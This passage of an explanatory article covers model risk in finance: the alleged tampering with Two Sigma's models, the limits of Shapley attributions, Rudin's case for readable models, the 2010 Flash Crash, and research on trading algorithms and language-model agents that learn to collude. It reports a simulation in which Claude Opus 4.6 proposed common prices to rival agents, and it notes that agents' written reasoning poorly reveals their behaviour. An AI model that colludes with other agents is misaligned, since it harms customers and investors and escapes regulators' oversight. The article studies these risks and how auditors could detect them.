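where $h$ is the share of the portfolio to hold, $\mu$ is the forecast return, $\sigma$ is the typical size of the stock's swings and $\gamma$ sets how cautious the firm is. Real optimisers handle thousands of assets together and allow for trading costs. Other programs then place the orders, usually in small pieces so as not to move the price.

Suppose three models predict that a stock will return 0.6%, −0.2% and 0.2% over the next week. The average is 0.2%. If the stock typically moves by 4% a week and $\gamma$ is 50, the firm puts 2.5% of the portfolio into it. If someone then changes the third model to copy the first, its forecast becomes 0.6%, the average rises to 0.33%, and the holding grows to 4.2%.

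The new average is also less accurate than the firm thinks. Averaging three models with independent errors of equal size cuts the typical error to 58% of a single model's, but only to 75% if one model copies another. The firm therefore bets more on weaker evidence, although each of the three forecasts looks ordinary.

### The SEC's case against the firm

In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment managers, settled a case against Two Sigma. According to the SEC's order, Two Sigma staff had recognised by March 2019 that people who built models could change the stored parameters of some models after the firm had approved them for trading. Two Sigma did not deal with the problem until August 2023.

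In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Some clients' funds gained over $400 million from trades the firm had not intended to make, while others did $165 million worse than they should have. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay a $90 million penalty, which also covered a separate breach of whistleblower rules. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

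The SEC sued the former employee, Jian Wu, that September. Its complaint, summarised in the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), alleges that Wu secretly changed at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. It also alleges that he told the firm the models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made their forecasts effectively replicate those of other Two Sigma models. If the dates are right, the firm had 32 months to fix the weakness before anyone exploited it.

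Prosecutors brought criminal charges of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering on the same day. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says Wu's motive was pay, which came to about $23 million for one year. The indictment also alleges that Wu tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform and, after the firm discovered the earlier changes, made more changes to hide them. Two Sigma fired Wu in 2024.

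These are allegations, and there appears to have been no trial. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges. Wu had earlier sued Two Sigma for defamation, and that case ended in 2024. West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* quotes the filing, which describes Wu as "an extraordinarily talented individual" whom the firm had paid accordingly.

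### How long a small loss takes to show

Nobody can tell that a parameter is wrong just by looking at it, since a value of 0.3 looks no more suspicious than 0.6. A wrong parameter is also hard to detect from trading results, because they are very noisy.

Suppose a strategy returns 10% in an average year, with typical swings of 10 percentage points either way, and a hidden change cuts the average to 8%. After $T$ years, the uncertainty in the measured average is $10/\sqrt{T}$ points. For a drop of $\delta$ to stand out from swings of size $\sigma$ by two standard errors, a common threshold, the firm has to wait

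$$T=\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2=\left(\frac{2\times 10}{2}\right)^2=100\text{ years}$$

Checking returns daily instead of yearly does not make a drop easier to detect, because a shorter period also contains a smaller loss. Over the 21 months of the alleged changes, the average annual return would have had to be about 15 percentage points lower for the drop to be noticeable.

A firm can detect a change much sooner by running the approved version of the model alongside the live one. Most swings in returns affect both versions and cancel out when the firm compares them. If the gap between their returns varies by only 1 point a year, a loss of 2 points stands out after one year. If the firm compares forecasts instead of returns, it can detect the change in a day, because the forecasts should be identical.

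Watching for a fall in the firm's total profit would have been misleading, because the unintended gains exceeded the losses by more than $235 million. The clients who lost money did not benefit from other clients' gains.

### Opacity or poor access control?

I would be a mistake to treat this mainly as a story about opaque models.

To prevent the changes, the firm could have stopped modellers from editing approved parameters, or automatically compared the live parameters with the approved ones. Neither measure requires understanding the model, so both work equally well on a model that nobody can explain and on a simple spreadsheet.

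Once someone could change the parameters, the models' opacity made the changes hard to spot. In a model that people could read, a colleague might have noticed that a number no longer made sense. If the allegations are true, one employee also kept secret something about the models that everyone else at the firm needed to know.

Two ordinary controls address this. A change log records who changed which parameter, when, and what the old value was. Modellers must not be able to edit the log, or someone could hide a change by editing its record. In independent validation, people who did not build the model test it on data they choose. This guards against misleading tests by the model's author, but a check before release cannot catch a change made afterwards, so a firm needs both controls.

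### Sharing out a forecast with Shapley values

Logs and validation don't show why a model makes a particular forecast. To explain a forecast, analysts in finance often use feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the model's inputs. "Feature" here means an input, such as a company's debt, and not a direction in the model's activations. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation fairly among the players of a game.

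Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the model's prediction when it knows only the inputs in $S$. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

This is the amount that input $i$ adds to the prediction, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. A model can't usually run with an input missing, so SHAP, a popular family of methods based on this formula, replaces the missing input with values from other examples and averages the resulting predictions.

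Take a model that forecasts a stock's return, in hundredths of a percent, from its recent price trend and its latest earnings news:

| Inputs known | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Trend only | 3 |
| News only | 2 |
| Both | 8 |

The trend adds 2 to the forecast if it is included first and 6 if it is included after the news, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The news adds 1 if included first and 5 if included after the trend, so its value is 3. The two values sum to 7, the difference between the full forecast of 8 and the starting point of 1.

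### What the attributions cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this tidy arithmetic can fail to answer very simple questions, such as whether raising an input would raise the output. Consider two models with a single input, which takes the values 0 to 4 equally often:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average | Shapley value at 3 |
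|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's output | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 4 | +2 |
| Model B's output | 0 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 4 | +2 |

When a model has only one input, that input's attribution must equal the output minus the average output, which is 6 − 4 = 2 for both models. But raising the input from 3 to 4 increases A's output by 3 and reduces B's by 3. Someone who saw only the +2 could not tell whether raising the input would increase or reduce the output.

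The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each attribution depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another common method. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, any test that relies only on such attributions satisfies

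$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the worst-case chance of finding it absent in a model that doesn't. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the attributions aren't guaranteed to do better than chance.

The theorem describes a worst case, which may be rare. To address this objection, Bilodeau and colleagues present a family of very simple curves for which the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at determining whether to raise or lower an input, or whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods, such as measuring the slope of the output, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did well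 on images.

Shapley values correctly divide a difference from the average among a model's inputs, but people go wrong when they read the result as a prediction of what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit, which does not follow.

They recommend deciding exactly what the question is, then running the model repeatedly with different inputs. In the example above, one extra run with the input at 4 answers the question. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single inputs fail even for extremely simple functions when some of the inputs are correlated, and proposes attributing predictions to groups of inputs instead. Correlated inputs are common in finance, where many measures of a company rise and fall together.

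Attributions would also have been an indirect way to catch the changes alleged at Two Sigma. They might have shown that two models relied on the same inputs, but comparing the models' forecasts would have revealed a copy directly.

### Rudin's case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations of this kind. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If explanations are right 90% of the time, a person affected by a decision can't know whether the explanation for their case is among the 10% that are wrong.

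An explanation can also predict a model's outputs while misdescribing how it works. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. An explanation that used race could match the model's predictions fairly well, even though the model never uses race. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions.

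Rudin proposes instead building models that people can read from the start. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person, but on data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The shorter model also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 items wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error ($1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73$).

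Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped far more, because the team could find and correct mistakes in the data.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her co-authors put the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and expect that black boxes would then rarely qualify.

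Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore a strong argument against secrecy, but weaker evidence about models that are too complex to follow.

The main reply is that complex models sometimes predict better. Rudin grants that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, though she thinks such models can be made partly interpretable without losing accuracy. For language, the readable weight-sparse transformers need at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Stock returns are a harder case for Rudin, because the data do have meaningful columns. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) found that neural networks and methods based on decision trees predicted returns better than linear regression, in some cases doubling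 the performance of leading regression-based strategies. They traced the gains to interactions between inputs that the simpler methods missed.

Rudin could answer that linear regression is not the best readable model, and the weaker rule would at least make firms check. But the case for a ban is much stronger in criminal justice than in trading, because Two Sigma could repay its clients, while nobody can give a prisoner back the years lost to a wrong score. A readable model would not have stopped the changes at Two Sigma unless someone had read it again after approving it.

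### US guidance on model risk

The main US guidance on such models is written for banks. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The regulators advise banks to validate a model before using it, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. They also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. They suggest that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical where a model's theory is hard to evaluate.

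The guidance advises banks to assess the risk of all their models together, including the ways models depend on one another or share data and assumptions. This advice fits the Two Sigma case closely, because a reviewer who examined fourteen models one at a time could approve each without noticing that it duplicated others.

The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. It covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are too new and changing too fast. It therefore applies to a bank's neural network for forecasting prices, but not to a language model that reads the news and places trades. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, said in *Model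 Risk Management* (2026) that the three agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including these newer systems.

None of this applies directly to Two Sigma, which is an investment adviser and not a bank. The SEC requires advisers to adopt written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the law, and it relied on that duty in its January 2025 order. The duty is general, so each firm must decide who may change a model's parameters and who checks. Both sets of rules also apply to one organisation at a time, so they don't cover how different firms' models can affect one another in a market.

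## The 2010 Flash Crash and trading algorithms that learn to collude

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. Within minutes the Dow Jones Industrial Average had fallen by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). It soon recovered much of that and closed 348 points down, as MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports. In the official account of the Flash Crash, several firms' programs did roughly what their designers intended, but together they produced a crash that none of the designers wanted.

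### Selling 9% of the volume

According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, jointly found that the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes. High volume usually means that many people want to buy, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth.

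High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They also resold contracts to one another, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds just after 2:45 while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

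All this trading added to the volume from which the selling program calculated its 9%. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then resell the same contracts until the volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though no new buyer has appeared. The regulators' report, reprinted in part in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), warns that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price much.

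The E-mini lost more than 5% in under five minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. By then, buyers were also disappearing from the market for individual shares, some of which briefly traded at one cent.

Regulators published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash, but the final report came out on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Even then, people disagreed about the cause. The large order made up only 1.3% of that day's trading in the contract. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records of every E-mini trade from that day and the previous three, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues had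 concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The two findings are compatible, since a trading pattern that does no harm on a calm day can deepen a fall during heavy selling.

In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. The 2010 report had not identified his role, and it is still unclear how much he contributed to the crash.

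The programs were mostly rule-based, and the selling program's rule can be stated in one sentence. The crash was hard to explain because it resulted from interactions among many traders, and no single firm had records for all of them.

### How restraint can pay without an agreement

Programs that learn can also cause harm together, in ways that are harder to notice. In a small game that illustrates this, two traders know that an asset is worth 24, and each chooses how much to buy in every round. The price equals their total order, so a trader who orders $x$ while the rival orders $y$ earns $(24-x-y)\,x$.

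| Orders | Price | First trader earns | Second trader earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 16 | 64 | 64 |
| 6 and 6 | 12 | 72 | 72 |
| 9 and 6 | 15 | 81 | 54 |

If the rival orders 8, the best reply is also 8, so when both order 8, neither trader can gain by changing alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and here it is the competitive outcome. Both traders would earn more if each ordered 6, as a cartel would. But in a single round, either one could then earn 9 more by switching to 9 while the other stayed at 6, so neither has a reason to keep ordering 6.

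Repeating the game changes this. Suppose both traders follow the same rule: order 6 in the first round and after any price of 12, and order 8 after any other price. A trader who cheats earns 81 once and 64 in every later round. Let $\rho$ be the value today of a profit of 1 in the next round. Restraint pays if

$$\frac{72}{1-\rho}\ge 81+\frac{64\rho}{1-\rho},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \rho\ge\frac{81-72}{81-64}=\frac{9}{17}\approx 0.53$$

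At $\rho=0.95$, restraint is worth 1,440, while cheating is worth only 1,297 if the punishment lasts forever. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating. One round at 64 instead of 72 costs the cheater 7.6 after discounting, less than the 9 gained, but two rounds cost 14.8. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) derive the same threshold for a standard model of trading.

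The traders never exchange messages. Each needs to see only the last price, and neither needs to know what a cartel is. The remaining question is whether a program could learn such a rule by trial and error.

### Two ways to learn restraint

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested this in a simulated market. In each round, two learning programs know the true value of a new asset and decide how much to trade. Noise traders place random orders. A third group of investors ignores news about the asset and buys more when its price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total order from the programs and the noise traders, but not who placed which part.

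The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,x)$ of the long-run value of placing order $x$ in situation $s$. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. After each round, the program updates one entry:

$$Q(s,x)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\rho\max_{x'}Q(s',x')\Big]$$

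Here $\pi$ is the profit just made, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\alpha$ sets how far one result moves the estimate. Dou and colleagues used $\alpha=0.01$ and $\rho=0.95$. The programs often choose orders at random at first, then increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate.

With little noise and many investors who ignore news, the programs learned to punish each other for trading aggressively. Their extra profit was about 0.75 on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. They earned about 10% more than competitive traders would, like earning 70 instead of 64 in the small game. When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively for a single round, it gained at the other's expense. In the next round both traded aggressively and lost money, and a weaker punishment continued for another round. When the researchers removed the last price from the information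 the programs could use, the extra profit fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the programs were using the price to detect and punish aggressive trading.

With a lot of noise, the last price reveals little about what the other program did, so punishment can't work. The programs still traded too cautiously, this time because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose that an aggressive order has a correct estimate of 100, a cautious one has an estimate of 98, and the best estimate in the next situation is always 100. An ordinary profit of 5 leaves the aggressive estimate where it was, since 5 + 95 = 100. An unlucky loss of 395 lowers it to 96:

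$$0.99\times100+0.01\times(-395+95)=96$$

The program now prefers the cautious order and rarely tries the aggressive one, so the mistake remains. An equally lucky profit of 405 would raise the estimate to 104, but the program would then keep placing the aggressive order, and ordinary profits would bring the estimate back down. The effect of bad luck therefore lasts longer than that of good luck, and luck affects aggressive orders more. If both programs learn this bias, they avoid aggressive orders and both profit.

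In the noisy market, the second program did not react when the researchers forced the first to cheat. Yet each program earned about 54 units per round, the same as in the quiet market. The investors who ignore news lost about 108 in the quiet market and about 88 in the noisy one, where the noise traders lost 20. In both markets, prices reflected less of what the programs knew, and trading became more expensive for everyone else.

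Dou and colleagues point out that antitrust enforcement looks for communication or evidence of shared intent, neither of which an investigator would find here. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (*Bloomberg Law*), Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so collusion without agreement or intent is a contradiction. This is a reasonable objection to the word, especially for the biased programs, which do not coordinate. But other investors lose money whatever the behavior is called, and a law that requires an agreement does not cover those losses.

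Programs that communicate in ordinary language leave more evidence that existing law can use. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that in a simulated business run by Andon Labs, an AI testing company, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked". Those messages are evidence of coordination, though it is still unclear whose intent they would prove.

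### Would it happen in a real market?

The simulation keeps the number of traders fixed, whereas high profits in a real market attract new firms. In the small game, a third trader who noticed the low price could order 6 and earn 36, cutting the other two traders' profits from 72 to 36 each. Dou and colleagues found that collusion weakened as they raised the number of programs towards nine, though not at every step in the quiet market. Entry is therefore a good reason to expect less collusion in busy markets, but a weaker one where only a few firms have the data and speed to compete.

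Training time is a bigger obstacle. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds before their behavior stabilized. At one round per second, 20 million rounds would take more than three years of US trading hours, and 50 billion would take about 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds train such programs in simulated markets before using them. This answers the objection about time, but a firm's simulator contains stand-ins for its rivals, and a punishment that works on the stand-ins may not work on the real rivals.

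The learning bias may also be easier to remove than Dou and colleagues suggest when they call it a generic feature of reinforcement learning. Tran and Yu reproduced the bias in a similar market and found that it disappeared when the program also updated its estimates for orders it had not placed, using what those orders would have earned. Trading firms could often estimate those earnings from market data, so sophisticated firms might avoid the bias without regulation.

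The best-known field evidence of algorithmic collusion comes from German petrol stations rather than trading. Assad and colleagues (2024) used abrupt changes in how stations set prices to infer which ones had adopted pricing software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that profit margins rose only when all local competitors had adopted it. That pattern is hard to explain if the software merely made each station more efficient. But petrol stations have few local rivals and post their prices in public, while traders on an exchange usually can't see who placed an order.

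### Language models as traders

Keppo and colleagues ran experiments in which language models set prices in a simulated market. Most of the sellers used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. The researchers made some sellers "patient" by telling them to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
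| Two with unequal access to data | 7% |
| Two patient, different model sizes | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Differences between firms therefore often weaken collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Customers were also worse off with three sellers than with two, so counting competitors can be misleading.

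But a high price doesn't prove that anyone is enforcing a cartel. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language-model agents reach the competitive outcome less reliably than markets of people, and collusion is only one possible reason. Tran and Yu designed a test to distinguish cartel enforcement from other causes. They copy a running market, including each agent's history and the upcoming random numbers, and force one agent in the copy to cheat for one round. If the rival then behaves differently in the two markets, the cheating must be the cause, apart from small irregularities in how the models run.

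None of the language models they tested as traders punished a rival for cheating unless instructed to, and most earned no more than competitive profits. A small Qwen model that they trained by reinforcement learning against copies of itself earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about what a cartel would earn. But its rival did not react to cheating. The model had learned to order an amount equal to the asset value given in its prompt, which happened to be profitable in that market.

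In their pricing experiments, two versions of the same model, trained against different rivals, both charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit when paired with copies of themselves. When one copy was forced to cut its price by 10%, the other copy's response depended on the version. One version did not respond, so the cut was profitable, while the other matched it in full, so the cut lost money. Nobody could have told the two versions apart from their prices or profits before the cut. Even the matching response was fragile, because it appeared in only four of nine training runs.

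The models' written reasoning was also a poor guide to their behavior. Several pricing agents wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, concludes that reading their reasoning is not enough to detect collusion, and notes that most of the evidence comes from simulated markets. The results so far give little reason to think that language-model traders are running cartels, but Tran and Yu trained only small models and warn against treating their findings as proof that deployed systems are safe.

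### When many models make the same mistake

Models can move a market together without responding to one another. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that trading agents that learn from similar data, or run the same underlying model, may make the same errors. *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls this "strategy homogenisation" and describes the resulting risks as plausible, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

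The arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose that 100 firms trade the same asset and each typically orders one unit too much or too little. If $c$ is the correlation between any two firms' errors, the typical size of the total error is

$$\sqrt{100\,(1+99c)}$$

If the errors are independent, most of them cancel and the total is 10 units, compared with 100 if they are identical. A correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice between any two firms, raises the total from 10 to 33.

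Financial authorities have raised the same concern. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that advanced AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. It also said that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, listed correlated markets among the main risks of AI and said that limited explainability makes models riskier. Its October 2025 report dealt mainly with how authorities could monitor the use of AI, which many had barely begun to do. The International Monetary Fund recommended in October 2024 that authorities and exchanges review their circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading after a sharp price move. None of these warnings is based on a crash that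 learned models are known to have caused.

Circuit breakers are the most established measure. The five-second pause in 2010 suggests that even a short halt can help, and US regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares. But a circuit breaker responds to sudden moves, so programs that slightly underbid for years would never trigger it. *Agentic Trading* also lists rules against manipulation and duties to report large positions. In 2012 the SEC required a single record of orders across US share and options markets, which addresses one of the problems that slowed the Flash Crash investigation. Model-risk guidance, by contrast, is addressed to individual banks.

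One remedy, limiting a program's memory, would make punishment harder to learn, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could worsen the bias against aggressive orders. Keppo and colleagues suggest encouraging firms to use different algorithms, which should also reduce shared errors, though their result on model size shows that only some kinds of difference help.

### Inspecting one trader's model

Someone who read the selling program before 6 May 2010 could have noticed that it ignored the price, and might have objected, but they could not have learned from the code how quickly other firms' programs would multiply the trading volume it relied on.

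The same limit applies to the small game. A trader who orders 6 after a price of 12 and 8 after any other price will keep the cartel going forever against a copy of itself. If its rival always orders 8, the first price is 14, and from then on both order 8 and compete. The trader's rule is the same in both cases, so inspecting the rule alone could not reveal whether it is harming anyone.

Inspection could still reveal how a model would react. An auditor could give the trader a last price of 15 instead of 12 and watch its order rise from 6 to 8. In a Q-learning program, the auditor could read this response from the table. In a neural network, the auditor could look for activations that track a rival's unexpected trade, remove them, and check whether the punishment stops.

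A biased program would not react this way and would only place orders that are too small. The firm has a commercial reason to find this fault, because a biased trader in Tran and Yu's market could gain 23% of a round's competitive profit by trading more aggressively once. If every firm corrected the bias, they would lose their shared extra profit. A firm whose program has learned to punish has no such reason to change it.

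To measure the joint effect, a regulator would need to run several firms' models, or good imitations of them, together in a replica of the market. It could then force one model to trade more aggressively and see whether the others respond, as Tran and Yu do. To test for herding, it could feed all the models the same bad news and add up their orders. Firms guard these models closely. The replica would also have to reproduce the noise and the other traders well, because both determined which kind of collusion appeared in Dou and colleagues' simulations.
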